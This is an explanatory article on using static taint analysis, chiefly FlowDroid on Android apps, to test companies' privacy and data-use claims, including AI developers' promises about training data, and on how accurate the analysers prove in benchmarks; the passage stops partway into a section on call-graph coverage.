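# Static taint analysis as a check on data-use claims: from Android privacy policies to AI developers' statements

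## What a data-use claim says and what a flow check can show

Static taint analysis is a technique for finding where a program can send sensitive information. An analyser reads the program's code without running it, marks the points where sensitive data enters, and reports the paths it finds from those points to places where data leaves. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used this technique to compare what Android apps do with the promises in their privacy policies. AI developers now make similar promises about the conversations and documents people give them, which raises the question of whether anyone could check those promises in the same way.

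A flow check tests a data-use claim, which is a company's public statement about what data it collects, where the data goes, what it uses the data for or how long it keeps it.

### The parts of a claim

The claims "we do not share your location with advertisers" and "we do not train on your conversations" each have three parts: some data (location, conversations), a recipient or a use (advertisers, training a model), and a rule, here a prohibition. Formal languages for privacy policies have much the same structure. *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent* (2024) defines a policy as a type of data plus rules for collecting it and passing it on. Each rule gives the conditions, the entity that may receive the data, and how that entity may use it. Purposes in this language can nest, so if newsletters count as a kind of advertisement, a rule about advertisements also covers newsletters.

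Ordinary policies are less specific than this. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) found 42 statements in an earlier version of Facebook's policy about information moving from one party to another, and 19 of them lacked at least one element, such as the recipient or the conditions. Anyone testing one of these incomplete statements against code must first guess the missing part.

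Denials need particular care because much of their meaning is in the qualifiers. A company can collect personal information to provide a service and truthfully deny collecting it for advertising. It can deny collecting data from minors while collecting it from adults, or admit to collecting data that it denies sharing. *PoliGraph* (2022) lists pairs like these, which seem contradictory only if the reader ignores the context. It also describes a vocabulary problem. A policy that admits to collecting "anonymous identifiers" and denies collecting "personal information" contradicts itself only if anonymous identifiers are a kind of personal information, and the policy may not define them that way. The same problem arises when comparing a sentence with a program.

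Data-use claims come in four kinds. A disclosure states that the company collects or shares something ("we collect your contacts"). A denial states that the company does not do something ("we never send your contacts to third parties"). A purpose limit restricts what the company uses data for ("we use your location only to provide the service"), and a time limit restricts how long the company keeps it ("we delete recordings after 30 days"). A single sentence often combines more than one kind of claim.

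### Why a false claim matters in law

In the United States, a false data-use claim can count as deception under consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, still applies the test in its policy statement on deception (FTC 1983). Under this test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses. The agency presumes that express claims are material, and it does not have to show that a claim actually deceived anyone. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, which matters for words like "share" and "train" that can have several meanings.

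The FTC has applied this reasoning to AI. In a January 2024 post, it warned companies that sell access to AI models that they may be liable if they promise not to train on customer data and then do so, whether directly or by a workaround. This applies whether the promise appeared in the terms of service or in an advertisement, and leaving out a material fact can matter as much as stating a false one. Another FTC post warned that surreptitiously and retroactively changing a policy to permit AI training may itself be unfair or deceptive, even if the company's practice then matches its policy. The FTC still uses this theory, as in its March complaint over the dating service OkCupid's alleged sharing of users' photos (FTC, 2026).

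Article 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), the GDPR, requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell that person the purposes for which it will use the data, the recipients or categories of recipient, and the storage period or the criteria that determine it. If the company later wants to use the data for another purpose, it must tell the person beforehand. The law therefore requires most of the statements that a checker would want to test. These rules may change for AI. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White reported in October 2026 that member states had agreed a position on amending the GDPR, including its treatment of AI training data. The European Parliament had yet to settle its own position, and the amendments are not law.

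### Sources, sinks and flows

To test a claim against a program, an analyst has to match the claim's nouns and verbs to points in the code. A source is a point where sensitive data enters, such as the call that returns a phone's location. A sink is a point where data leaves the program or where the program uses it in a way the claim restricts, such as a call that sends data to an advertising company's server. For the sentence about conversations, the sink would be a job that trains a model.

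The analyser attaches a label, called a taint, to data at the source and passes it on to everything the program computes from that data. If an app reads the latitude, rounds it and pastes it into a web address, the address is tainted too. When a tainted value reaches a sink, the analyser reports a path from the source to the sink.

Information can flow through a program explicitly or implicitly. In an explicit flow, the program copies the data or computes directly with it. *Towards a Flow- and Path-Sensitive Information Flow Analysis* (2017) gives the example `p := s`, where `s` is secret and `p` is public. In an implicit flow, the secret determines which branch of the program runs, and an observer can infer something about the secret from the result. For example, an app might request one advertisement when the phone is inside a hospital and another elsewhere. The app sends no coordinates,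 but whoever serves the advertisement learns something about where the user is.

Explicit and implicit flows can leak the same amount of information. A function that returns `input % 2`, the remainder after division by two, reveals whether a number is odd. So does a function that tests the remainder and returns "false" if it is 1 and "true" otherwise, though it never copies the input into its answer. *NIFuzz* (2025) uses similar examples and counts exactly one bit of leakage in each. Yet according to *Liberalizing Dependency* (2010), a number of security analyses deliberately ignore implicit flows. One reason it suggests is that explicit flows are more attractive to attackers and more often point to a real mistake in the program's logic. Ignoring implicit flows may be reasonable when the goal is to catch careless programmers, but a check on a company's denial would then miss a known way for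 data to leak.

Static analysis looks for flows by examining code without executing it, so it can find a transmission that happens only when a user opens an obscure settings page. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does, for instance by capturing an app's network traffic during ten minutes of use. A recorded transmission certainly took place, but the recording covers only what the program did in those ten minutes. Dynamic analysis can also miss implicit flows, in which data influences the program's behavior by determining which branch it takes, because a single run takes one branch and leaves no trace of the other. *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis* (2015) notes that purely dynamic techniques cannot detect some implicit flows at all.

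A static analysis is sound if it misses no real flow within its stated model of the program. If a sound analyser finds no path from location to network, then no run that fits the model sends the location over the network. Early work aimed for soundness. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), Denning and Denning described a check, simple enough to build into a compiler, that could prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential inputs. Specialists in dynamic analysis use "sound" to mean nearly the reverse. As Smaragdakis (2016) pointed out, a "sound" dynamic analysis is typically one that warns only of true bugs, while a sound static analysis is one that catches them all.

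Precision is the share of reported flows that are real, and recall is the share of real flows that the analyser reports. If a set of apps contains ten real flows and an analyser reports five, of which four are real, its precision is 80% and its recall 40%.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an analyser that reported a flow from every source to every sink would miss nothing, but nobody would use it. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that false alarms, though supposed to be less serious than missed violations, can be almost as bad in practice. This leaves toolmakers little room to be over-cautious, so most give up some soundness.

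### Which claims a path bears on

Denials are the claims best suited to a flow check. For example, "We never send your contacts to third parties" translates almost word for word into a source, a set of sinks and the claim that no path connects them.

A flow check can also test disclosures. Few people will mind if a company says that it collects contacts and its app does not. The more serious failure is an omission, where an analyser finds a path for data that the policy never mentions. Ebrahimi, Tushev and Mahmoud (2019), in *Mobile App Privacy in Software Engineering Research*, found that mismatches between policies and apps often take this form. No single sentence in the policy is then false, but the reader is wrong to assume that the list was complete. Whether that amounts to deception depends on how much the omission matters. A flow check cannot test a warning that a company "may" use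 information in some way. Such a warning does not constrain the company, as Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) observed in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, so no behaviour could contradict it.

Purpose limits are harder to check, because purposes are not written in code. Tschantz and colleagues divide them into "not-for" rules, which forbid a purpose, and "only-for" rules, which forbid all purposes except those on a list. Their example is a physician who forwards a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the physician owns. The motive could be a diagnosis or a fee, and the forwarding looks the same either way. They propose that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can then model the situation as states and actions, score how well each action serves the purpose in each state, and find the plans that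 have the highest expected score and no useless steps. If none of those plans includes the action, it was not for that purpose. For instance, if the X-ray had already made the diagnosis plain, forwarding it would be redundant and so could not have been for diagnosis. But if at least one of those plans includes the action, the auditor has learned only that the action could have been for that purpose.

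A flow check has the same limit. One would expect a path from the location sensor to a weather company's server both in an app that uses location "only to provide the forecast" and in one that also builds advertising profiles. A path to an advertising network is far more informative, but only because the recipient's identity indicates the likely purpose. The claim "We do not train on your conversations" is unusual. It has the form of a not-for rule, but training is a recognisable computation with its own code and input files. Someone who could see that code could treat the training job as a sink and test the sentence as a denial that conversations reach it.

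Flow checks are least suited to claims about time limits. A path shows that a recording reached a database, but not how long it stays there. An analyst could look for code that deletes the recording after 30 days, but the deletion may depend on a database setting, and backup copies may be deleted on a different schedule.

### Refuting is easier than confirming

One real path is enough to refute a denial. If an app contains working code that reads the location and sends it to an advertiser, "we do not share your location with advertisers" is false, however many other paths are clean. However, the analyser may have reported a path that no run of the program could follow, or one through a feature that the company never switched on. The data, the recipient and the act also have to match the claim, including its qualifiers. For example, a path that operates only after the user consents does not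 contradict a promise never to share without consent. Because these questions concern one specific stretch of code, a person can usually answer them.

The absence of a path is much weaker evidence. It supports a denial only if the analysis is sound, has the right list of sources and sinks, and covers all the relevant code. Analyses are almost never fully sound. Benjamin Livshits and nine other specialists wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that avoids deliberately unsound choices. They call the better tools "soundy", meaning mostly sound, with known exceptions. Two common exceptions in Java, the language of many Android apps, are reflection and native code. Reflection lets a program choose by name, while running, which code to use, and ignoring it can hide much of the program from the analysis. Native code is compiled separately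 from the Java part and can have effects that the analyser does not detect.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Take the analyser that finds four real flows in ten, and give it an app with exactly one flow from location to an advertiser. If that flow is typical, the analyser will report nothing six times out of ten, and the false denial will look clean. Now take 100 apps that all make the same denial, and suppose that 20 of them break it through one flow each. Ignoring false alarms, the analyser flags 8 apps and passes 92, of which 12 are still breaking their promise. Before the check, the chance that any given app's denial was false was 20%. After a clean result it is 12 in 92, or about 13%. In general, if a share *b* of denials are false and the analyser has recall *r*, the chance that a denial is false despite a clean result is

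*b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *b*).

This falls to zero only when recall reaches 100%.

An app with several forbidden flows is easier to catch. If an app has three, and the analyser has an independent 60% chance of missing each one, it would miss all three about 22% of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though. If the flows all run through the same advertising library, and that library relies on reflection, the analyser will probably miss them together. A company that wanted to hide a flow would also put it where analysers are known to be weak, so average recall is a poor guide to how well an analyser detects deliberate evasion.

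A flow check also needs access to all the relevant code, which a better analyser cannot provide. A weather app, for example, must send the user's location to its maker's server, and the server can pass it on to advertisers. The code on the phone then contains no path to any advertiser, so even a perfectly sound analysis of that code would report none. This is the normal situation for the claim "we do not train on your conversations", because a chat app that relies on a remote model has to send the conversation to the company's servers to get a reply. Any training would happen there, in code that is not on the phone.

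## How static taint analysis follows data through an Android app

FlowDroid is a free program that searches Android apps for paths from sources to sinks. It works on the compiled app that users install, so an analyst doesn't need the developer's source code or cooperation. Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues described its design in *FlowDroid* (2014). In *Implementation and Evaluation of a Static Backwards Data Flow Analysis in FlowDroid* (2021), Lange calls FlowDroid the de facto standard for taint analysis on Android.

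A small diary app can illustrate each step of the analysis. The app reads the phone's location when it opens, stores the location in the day's entry, and sends it to a server when the user closes the app. In simplified Java:

```
 1  class Diary extends Activity {
 2    Entry today = new Entry();
 3    void onStart() {
 4      Entry e = today;
 5      String here = gps.readLocation();
 6      e.place = here;
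 7      here = "";
 8    }
 9    void onStop() {
10      String text = label(today.place);
11      net.send(text);
12    }
13    String label(String p) { return "Written at " + p; }
14  }
```

An `Entry` has two text fields, `place` and `title`. Line 5 is the source and line 11 is the sink. The location reaches the network, but the path is not obvious from the code. The app stores the location under the name `e` and reads it back under the name `today`. The variable that first held the location is blank by the end of line 7, and no line in the app connects `onStart` to `onStop`.

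### From the installed package to a call graph

An Android app comes as a compressed archive called an APK. FlowDroid unpacks it and reads three kinds of file. The manifest lists the app's components, such as its screens and background services. Layout files describe what appears on each screen, and can name the method that runs when the user presses a button. They also help identify sources, because FlowDroid cannot tell a password box from any other text box by the code alone. Bytecode files contain the program itself.

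FlowDroid translates this bytecode into Jimple, an intermediate language in which each statement does only one thing. Line 10 of the diary becomes roughly:

```
t = this.today
q = t.place
text = this.label(q)
```

Because Jimple has few kinds of statement, a short list of rules can cover all of them.

The analyser then has to work out where the program starts. An ordinary Java program begins with a method called `main`, but an Android app has no such method. Instead, Android itself calls the app's lifecycle methods: `onStart` when a screen appears, `onStop` when it disappears, and several others. FlowDroid therefore writes an artificial main method that plays the part of Android. For the diary it looks like this in outline:

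```
d = new Diary()
d.onCreate()
repeat any number of times:
    d.onStart()
    d.onResume()
    any callbacks, in any order
    d.onPause()
    d.onStop()
d.onDestroy()
```

A callback is a method that Android runs in response to an event, such as a button press or a change of location. FlowDroid cannot predict which events will happen, so it allows for callbacks in any order, and for an app's components running one after another in any order. Examining every order separately would take too long, so FlowDroid merges its findings wherever two paths through the program meet.

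Apps can register new callbacks while they run. To find these, FlowDroid builds a provisional call graph from the lifecycle methods and scans it for registrations. It adds the callbacks it finds and, because those can register others, repeats the scan until it finds nothing new. FlowDroid also ties each callback to its screen, so a button's code can run only while that screen is active. Arzt and colleagues found that this reduced false alarms and running time.

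The final call graph starts at the artificial main method. In the diary, it leads from there to `onStart` and `onStop`, and from `onStop` to `label` and `send`. If several classes have a method called `send`, the analyser must also estimate which kinds of object `net` could hold. A missing call is serious because the analyser never follows data into the called method.

### Rules for spreading taint

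FlowDroid records taint as a set of access paths. An access path is a variable followed by a chain of fields, such as `today.place`. Each path in the set refers to a value that may have come from a source. A tainted object taints everything inside it, so a taint on `today` would cover `today.place` and `today.title`.

*Highly Precise Taint Analysis for Android Applications* (Fritz, Arzt and colleagues, 2013) gives formal rules for how each statement changes this set. The table lists the main ones, where *T* is the set of tainted access paths before the statement. A call to a source also adds the variable that receives its result to the set.

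| Statement | Effect on *T* |
|---|---|
| `x = y` | If `y` is in *T*, add `x`. If only part of it is, such as `y.f`, add `x.f`. |
| `x = a + b` | If `a` or `b` is in *T*, add `x`. |
| `x.f = y` | If `y` is in *T*, add `x.f` and search for other names for the same object. If not, remove `x.f`. |
| `x = "home"` or `x = new Entry()` | Remove `x` and every access path that starts with `x`. |
| `a[i] = y` | If `y` is in *T*, add the whole array `a`. If not, remove nothing. |
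| the call `b = o.m(a)`, where `m` names its parameter `p` | Inside `m`, rename `a` to `p` and `o` to `this`. |
| `return r` at the end of that call | Back in the caller, rename `r` to `b` and `this` to `o`. Drop the method's other local variables. |

The next table applies these rules to the diary in the order the lines run. It omits Jimple's temporary variables and shortens `this.today` to `today`.

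| Point in the program | Tainted access paths | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After line 4 | none | No source has run. |
| After line 5 | `here` | The source returns the location. |
| After line 6 | `here`, `e.place`, `today.place` | The field write taints `e.place`, and `today` is another name for `e`. |
| After line 7 | `e.place`, `today.place` | A blank string overwrites `here`. |
| In the artificial main method, after `onStart` | `d.today.place` | The local variables are gone, and `this` becomes `d`. |
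| Before line 10 | `today.place` | `d` becomes `this` again. |
| Start of line 13 | `today.place`, `p` | The call passes `today.place` in as `p`. |
| After line 10 | `today.place`, `text` | The joined string comes back as `text`. |
| At line 11 | `today.place`, `text` | `text` reaches the sink, so FlowDroid reports a path. |

The table covers the first time the user opens the diary. When the user opens it again, `today.place` still holds the old location, so it is already tainted at line 4.

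FlowDroid records which statement and access path produced each tainted access path. It can therefore report the whole route from line 5 to line 11, which a human reviewer can check.

These rules don't cover `if` statements, so they miss implicit flows. If the diary sent the fixed word "away" whenever `today.place` differed from the user's home address, no rule would taint that word. In their 2014 design, Arzt and colleagues assumed that attackers do not use implicit flows, which they considered reasonable given the malware of the time. Lange's 2021 version includes a rule for implicit flows.

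### Turning the problem into a search through a graph

A program can have a huge number of possible routes through it, so the analyser needs an efficient way to apply these rules. FlowDroid uses IFDS, a method that Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv published in 1995 in *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability*. IFDS turns each "interprocedural, finite, distributive, subset" problem into a search for paths in a graph.

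Each node in this graph pairs a point in the program with one possible fact, here a tainted access path. An edge shows that one fact before a statement leads to another fact after it. A special fact, written 0, is always true and serves as the starting point for new taints. If (*n*, *d*) means that fact *d* holds just before line *n*, the diary's graph contains these edges:

(5, 0) → (6, `here`) → (7, `e.place`)

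The analyser checks whether a variable is tainted at a given line by looking for a valid path from the start of the program to the node for that variable at that line.

The analysis works only if the set of possible facts is finite. A chain of linked objects could otherwise produce `x.next`, `x.next.next` and so on without end. FlowDroid limits access paths to five fields by default, and a shortened path covers every longer path that begins with it.

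The rules must also be distributive, meaning that the analyser gets the same answer whether it handles facts together or one at a time. If *f* is the effect of a statement, and *A* and *B* are sets of facts, then

*f*(*A* ∪ *B*) = *f*(*A*) ∪ *f*(*B*).

The rule for `x = a + b` passes this test because a taint on either `a` or `b` is enough to taint `x`. A rule that tainted `x` only when both were tainted would fail, because it would add `x` when given both taints together but not when given either one alone. This matters for privacy because some data is sensitive only in combination, such as a name and a medical appointment, and an analysis that keeps one fact per access path cannot express that directly.

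Some paths in the graph can't occur when the program runs. Suppose another method in the diary calls `label("home")` and shows the result on screen. A search that doesn't match calls with their returns could enter `label` from line 10, carrying the real location, and return to the other call, so the text on screen would wrongly look tainted. Reps and colleagues prevent this by numbering the calls and pairing each call with its return, like opening and closing brackets. A path that enters through call 1 must leave through return 1.

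Matching the brackets takes extra time. If the program's flow graph has *E* edges and *D* possible facts, the worst-case running time grows in proportion to *ED*³, compared with *ED*² for a search that ignores the brackets. The difference can be much smaller in practice. In Reps and colleagues' early experiments on C programs, where *D* ranged from 70 to 142, matching the brackets took at most 3.4 times as long as ignoring them. Once the algorithm has established that a tainted `p` makes `label` return a tainted string, it can also save work by reusing that result at every other call to `label`.

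FlowDroid builds only the parts of the graph that tainted data reaches, but large apps can still take a long time. The documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *FlowDroid Static Data Flow Tracker* describes optional time limits. When the main search reaches its limit, FlowDroid returns the paths it has found so far. When the search for callbacks reaches its limit, FlowDroid continues with an incomplete call graph. An empty report is therefore weaker evidence if the run hit one of these limits.

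### Finding other names for the same object

In the diary, `e` and `today` are aliases, meaning two names for one object. Line 6 writes the location to `e.place`, and line 10 reads it from `today.place`. An analyser that followed only the name `e` would lose track of the location at the end of `onStart`.

FlowDroid deals with this by searching backward whenever the program writes tainted data into a field. It works back from line 6 to line 4, where it finds that `e` is a copy of `today`. It then starts a new forward search with `today.place`. Fritz and colleagues had tried working out all aliases in advance, but this was too imprecise, and it was usually too slow because it covered every variable instead of only the tainted ones.

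Searching backward for aliases can cause false alarms, because an alias can exist before the app stores sensitive data in it. Suppose an app makes `b` another name for `a`, sends `b.place`, and then stores the location in `a.place`. The app doesn't leak the location, because `b.place` didn't contain it when it was sent. FlowDroid therefore marks the taint on each alias as inactive until the forward search passes the statement that stored the tainted data, and only active taints can trigger a report.

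The backward search also has to distinguish between calls to the same method. Suppose a helper method, `save(text, entry)`, stores text in an entry, and the app calls it once with the location and once with the word "home". Inside `save`, the entry becomes tainted only if `text` was tainted when the method started. FlowDroid passes that condition along whenever it switches between the forward and backward searches. Otherwise it would wrongly taint the entry that contains only "home".

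### Telling similar things apart

Specialists describe the precision of an analysis by listing the distinctions it can make, which they call sensitivities. FlowDroid has four of them:

- Flow sensitivity means that the order of statements matters. FlowDroid treats `here` as tainted after line 5 but clean after line 7.
- Context sensitivity means keeping different calls to the same method apart, as with `label(today.place)` and `label("home")`.
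- Field sensitivity means keeping the fields of an object apart. If line 10 read `today.title` instead of `today.place`, FlowDroid would report nothing.
- Object sensitivity means keeping objects of the same class apart. If the app also created a sample entry for new users, storing a location in `today` would not taint the sample.

FlowDroid is not path-sensitive, meaning it doesn't keep track of which branch of an `if` statement the program took. For example, an app might read the location only if a setting is on, and send a message only if the same setting is off. FlowDroid could still combine the two branches into one path that no run could follow. Li, Bissyandé and colleagues reviewed 124 papers from 2011 to 2015 in *Static Analysis of Android Apps* and found that very few approaches were path-sensitive. The number of paths to track can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

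### Where the lists of sources and sinks come from

FlowDroid needs a list of the methods that count as sources and sinks. Android 4.2 had about 110,000 public methods, too many to classify by hand, and each new version adds more. *A Machine-learning Approach for Classifying and Categorizing Android Sources and Sinks* (Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden, 2014) presented SuSi, a tool that produces the list by machine learning.

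Under one definition, a source is a call that reads from a shared resource, such as the phone's hardware, its files or the network, and returns a value that is not constant. A sink is a call that takes a value from the app and writes it to such a resource.

The researchers labelled 779 methods by hand, 13% as sources, 22% as sinks and the rest as neither. They described each method by 144 features, such as whether its name starts with "get" and whether data flows from an internal "read" call to the method's result. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to label the remaining methods. Precision and recall both reached about 92% in tests on the labelled methods, but neither rose above about 60% without the features based on data flow. SuSi then sorts the results into 12 categories of source and 15 of sink, such as contacts and network. An analyst needs categories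 like these to compare an app with its privacy policy.

Treating only the methods that require the user's permission as sensitive would be simpler, but it would miss some leaks. Rasthofer and colleagues found malware that read the name of the phone's network operator, which required no permission, and sent it to a server. They also wrote a test app that estimated the user's location from the identity of the nearest mobile phone mast and saved the result through a little-known system method. None of the four existing analysis tools they ran on this app detected the leak.

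SuSi's list can also be too broad. Its definition of a source does not require the data to be private, so a later sorting step has to filter out harmless values. *Negative Results of Fusing Code and Documentation* (2023) reports far more false positives in real use than SuSi's original evaluation suggested, mainly because many of the listed sources do not return sensitive data. A path from one of these sources may be real, but it has no bearing on a privacy claim. *Negative Results* also found no other attempt since 2014 to identify Android's sources and sinks automatically.

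Someone checking a single claim can avoid part of this problem, because FlowDroid accepts a list written by the user. To check "we never send your contacts to third parties", the user could list as sources only the few methods that read contacts. Sinks are harder to list, because the same network method can send data to the app's own server or to an advertiser, depending on the address.

### Library code and links between components

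Even the short diary app relies on library code, because joining two strings with `+` in Java uses methods from the standard library. Analysing the whole library again for every app would be slow, and the approximations involved could add false alarms. FlowDroid therefore uses short rules, called summaries, in place of library methods. Under one summary, a string-builder becomes tainted when the app adds tainted text to it. Under another, adding one tainted item to a set taints the whole set. If a library method has no summary, the 2014 version analyses its code in full.

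FlowDroid cannot do that for native code, such as functions written in C. It has specific rules for the most common native methods. For all others, it taints the result and all the arguments if any input is tainted. Arzt and colleagues acknowledge that this default is neither entirely sound nor as precise as possible.

The earliest summaries were written by hand, which is hard to keep up as Android grows. *StubDroid* (Arzt and Bodden, 2016) introduced a tool that generates them automatically from the library's compiled code. According to Paderborn University's *StubDroid* page, the tool needs to create each summary only once, and any number of later analyses can use it. FlowDroid now uses StubDroid summaries by default.

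Messages between an app's components create another gap in the analysis. Suppose the diary passed the location to a second screen, which sent it to the server. Android apps pass data between screens in a message called an intent. An intent can name the screen to open, or it can describe an action, such as "view this document", and leave Android to choose a suitable component. Android makes the connection while the app is running, so the code contains no direct call from one screen to the other. The 2014 version of FlowDroid treats sending an intent as a sink and receiving one as a source. It would therefore report one flow from the location to the intent and another from the intent to the server, without showing that they form a single path.

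Li, Bartel and colleagues (2014), in *I know what leaked in your pocket*, addressed this with a tool, IccTA. It uses another program, Epicc, to work out which components each intent could reach. It then rewrites the app's code so that the sender calls the receiver directly, and runs a modified version of FlowDroid on the result. The problem is common. The researchers counted 90,828 calls between components in 3,000 apps, and almost exactly half of the calls that open a new screen in the most common way did not name the screen. IccTA reported 147 leaks between components, in 14 apps.

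Amandroid, another Android analyser, also follows data between components. It calculates what every object variable in the app could refer to. FlowDroid analyses only objects connected to the chosen sources and sinks, so it is usually faster.

### One line that hides the flow, and one that invents a flow

A change to line 11 of the diary is enough to hide the leak:

```
11  net.getClass().getMethod(settings.get("action"), String.class).invoke(net, text);
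```

This line uses reflection to run a method whose name it takes from the app's settings. If the setting is "send", the app behaves as before. But FlowDroid can resolve a reflective call only when the method's name appears in the code as a fixed string. Here it cannot determine which method will run, so the call graph has no link to `send`. The analysis still marks `text` as tainted, but it finds no sink and reports nothing.

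Native code could also hide the leak if line 11 passed `text` to a C function that opened its own network connection. If the C function only altered the text and returned it to the Java code for sending, FlowDroid would still detect the leak, because its default rule would keep the returned text tainted.

To produce a false alarm instead, restore line 11 and change line 10:

```
10  String text = label(new String[] {today.place, "home"}[1]);
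```

This line puts the location and the word "home" into an array, then picks out the item at position 1. Java counts positions from zero, so that item is "home", and the app never sends the location. FlowDroid does not distinguish positions in an array. It treats the whole array as tainted once the location goes in, along with anything that comes out, and so reports a leak that cannot happen.

A similar false alarm can arise when an app erases data through an alias. If the diary made `copy` another name for `today` and then blanked `copy.place`, the location would be gone, but FlowDroid would clear the taint only from `copy.place` and not from `today.place`. To clear both, it would have to prove that the two names always refer to the same object, which Arzt and colleagues expected to take a lot of computation.

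A person reading the report could dismiss either of these false alarms in a few minutes, but in the reflection example the analysis produces no report to read.

### What the method assumes

A clean result from this kind of analysis supports a company's denial only if six assumptions hold.

1. All the relevant code is visible and in the call graph. Reflection and native code can break this assumption, and so can code that an app downloads after installation. In their review of 124 papers, Li and colleagues found no single approach that handled all the difficulties of analysing Android apps.

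2. The lists of sources and sinks are complete. If the list leaves out a method that reveals the user's location, the analyser will not follow the data that the method returns.

3. Every operation has a known propagation rule. For ordinary statements, the rule follows from the programming language. For code that the analyser cannot read, the rule is a guess. If line 10 passed the location through a learned model, for example, FlowDroid's default would simply taint whatever came out.

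4. Taint is yes or no. Exact coordinates get the same mark as the name of the country they are in, and so does an average calculated from thousands of readings. Fritz and colleagues note that FlowDroid could record different kinds of taint, but that would still not measure how much information remains.

5. The code examined is the code that runs. A result applies to one version of an app, and developers release updates often. *EvoTaint* (2026) describes a tool that analyses only the effects of each update, which cut the time for checking later versions by 52% to 69% on average. A company can also change what an installed app does by changing a setting on its server.

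6. The question ends at the sink. After line 11, the diary's location is on a server, where the analysis cannot follow it.

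## Tests of how much the analysers find

To measure an analyser's precision and recall, researchers need apps whose actual data flows they already know. Commercial apps don't come with a list of their flows, so most tests use small apps that researchers have written with leaks in known places. With suitable settings, FlowDroid finds most of the leaks in these apps, but it did much worse in the most direct test on commercial apps.

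### DroidBench

FlowDroid's developers created the best-known set of test apps, DroidBench, to evaluate their tool. Each app poses a particular difficulty, such as a leak that happens only after a callback. One of the simplest, DirectLeak1, reads the phone's identifier and sends it in a text message. Some apps contain no leak, to test for false alarms.

The first version of the DroidBench test suite had 39 apps. In 2014, FlowDroid's developers reported that it found 26 of the suite's 28 leaks, a recall of 93%, with a precision of 86%. Two commercial analysers, IBM's AppScan Source and HP's Fortify SCA, found 14 and 17 leaks respectively. The test left out implicit flows, which were beyond the scope of all three tools.

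Both the tool and the benchmark have changed since then. DroidBench 3.0 has 190 test cases, and several research teams contributed to it. Some of the newer cases are designed to expose weaknesses in existing analysers.

### Independent tests on the same apps

DroidBench originally recorded how many leaks each app contained, but not which ones, so an analyser could get full marks for reporting the wrong leak. Some of the counts were also wrong. Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018), in *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, describe an app listed as having one leak that had none. They specified the source and sink for each test case and ran six analysers with their default settings.

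Pauck and colleagues gave each tool an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is low if either of them is low. FlowDroid scored about 0.60 on DroidBench 3.0. It matched its developers' published accuracy on a small part of an older version of DroidBench, which was the only published accuracy figure the researchers could reproduce for any of the six tools. FlowDroid's score varied greatly with the type of difficulty, from 1.00 for telling fields and objects apart and 0.90 for callbacks to 0.10 for reflection and zero for native code and implicit flows. The zero for implicit flows reflects the default settings, and newer versions of FlowDroid can follow these flows if the user turns that option on.

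Settings greatly affect these comparisons. The version of FlowDroid that Qiu, Wang and Rubin tested in *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2018) had 43 settings, and earlier studies had rarely reported which ones they used. *The Impact of Tool Configuration Spaces* (2021) notes that the number of possible combinations makes it hard even for developers to understand what such tools can do. Qiu and colleagues gave three analysers the same sources and sinks, matched their other settings as closely as possible, and worked out the expected flows by hand. On 109 DroidBench apps, FlowDroid combined with IccTA had a precision of 90% and a recall of 81%.

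Even so, Qiu and colleagues could not reproduce most of the accuracy figures in earlier papers. For example, Amandroid's developers had reported F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.96 on DroidBench, but Amandroid scored 0.68 in the new test. The results differed mainly because earlier teams had tested their tools on small selections of apps.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on DroidBench 3.0 in *Analyzing Android Taint Analysis Tools* (2021). FlowDroid missed 45 of 158 expected flows and reported 15 false ones, giving a recall of 72% and a precision of 88%. In 13 of the 45 misses, FlowDroid did not recognise the source because the app called it through reflection. An overall score therefore depends partly on how many test apps the benchmark's makers wrote for each difficulty.

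### Tests on commercial apps

Nobody knows every flow in a commercial app, and there are too many possible flows to check by hand. In 30 apps from Google Play, Pauck and colleagues counted 841,514 pairs of a source and a sink. The six analysers they ran reported 1,007 possible leaks, but more than one analyser found only 26 of them. The researchers inspected those 26 and confirmed 22.

FlowDroid found all 22 leaks and reported none of the four false ones, although it finished only 18 of the 30 apps in the time allowed. Its recall may still have been below 100%, because the list could include only leaks that at least two of the six analysers had found, which left out any that all six had missed.

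Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing flows that had to exist. An app with a login screen must send the user's credentials over the internet, and known spyware sends private data to its server. The researchers identified 82 expected flows in 25 Google Play apps and gave FlowDroid up to three days and 256 GB of memory for each app. FlowDroid crashed on 11 of them. Among the other 14, it found expected flows in only two, mainly because the apps used callbacks and reflection in ways that the benchmarks did not cover. Four identical runs of Amandroid on one app produced 0, 3, 28 and 43 flows.

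This test comes closest to auditing an ordinary app, but it is small and used a version of FlowDroid from January 2019. The researchers were working with the developers to fix some of the failures, so the current version may do better.

Researchers can also plant leaks in existing apps, so that they know what an analyser should find. *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation* (2018) describes such a test of seven tools. Tracing the missed leaks to their causes revealed 13 previously undocumented flaws.

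Malware is another source of test cases. Islam and Guan (2026) note in *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* that the TaintBench suite, published in 2022, consists of real Android malware with documented flows, so it can test an analyser on code that was not written for testing. But results on malware may not carry over to a commercial app, where the disputed flow may run through a large advertising library.

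### How much of an app reaches the call graph

Islam and Guan's own study covers far more apps but tests only the first stage of the analysis. An analyser can follow data only through code it knows the app can reach, so the researchers checked how many of the sensitive methods an app calls when it runs also appear in its call graph.

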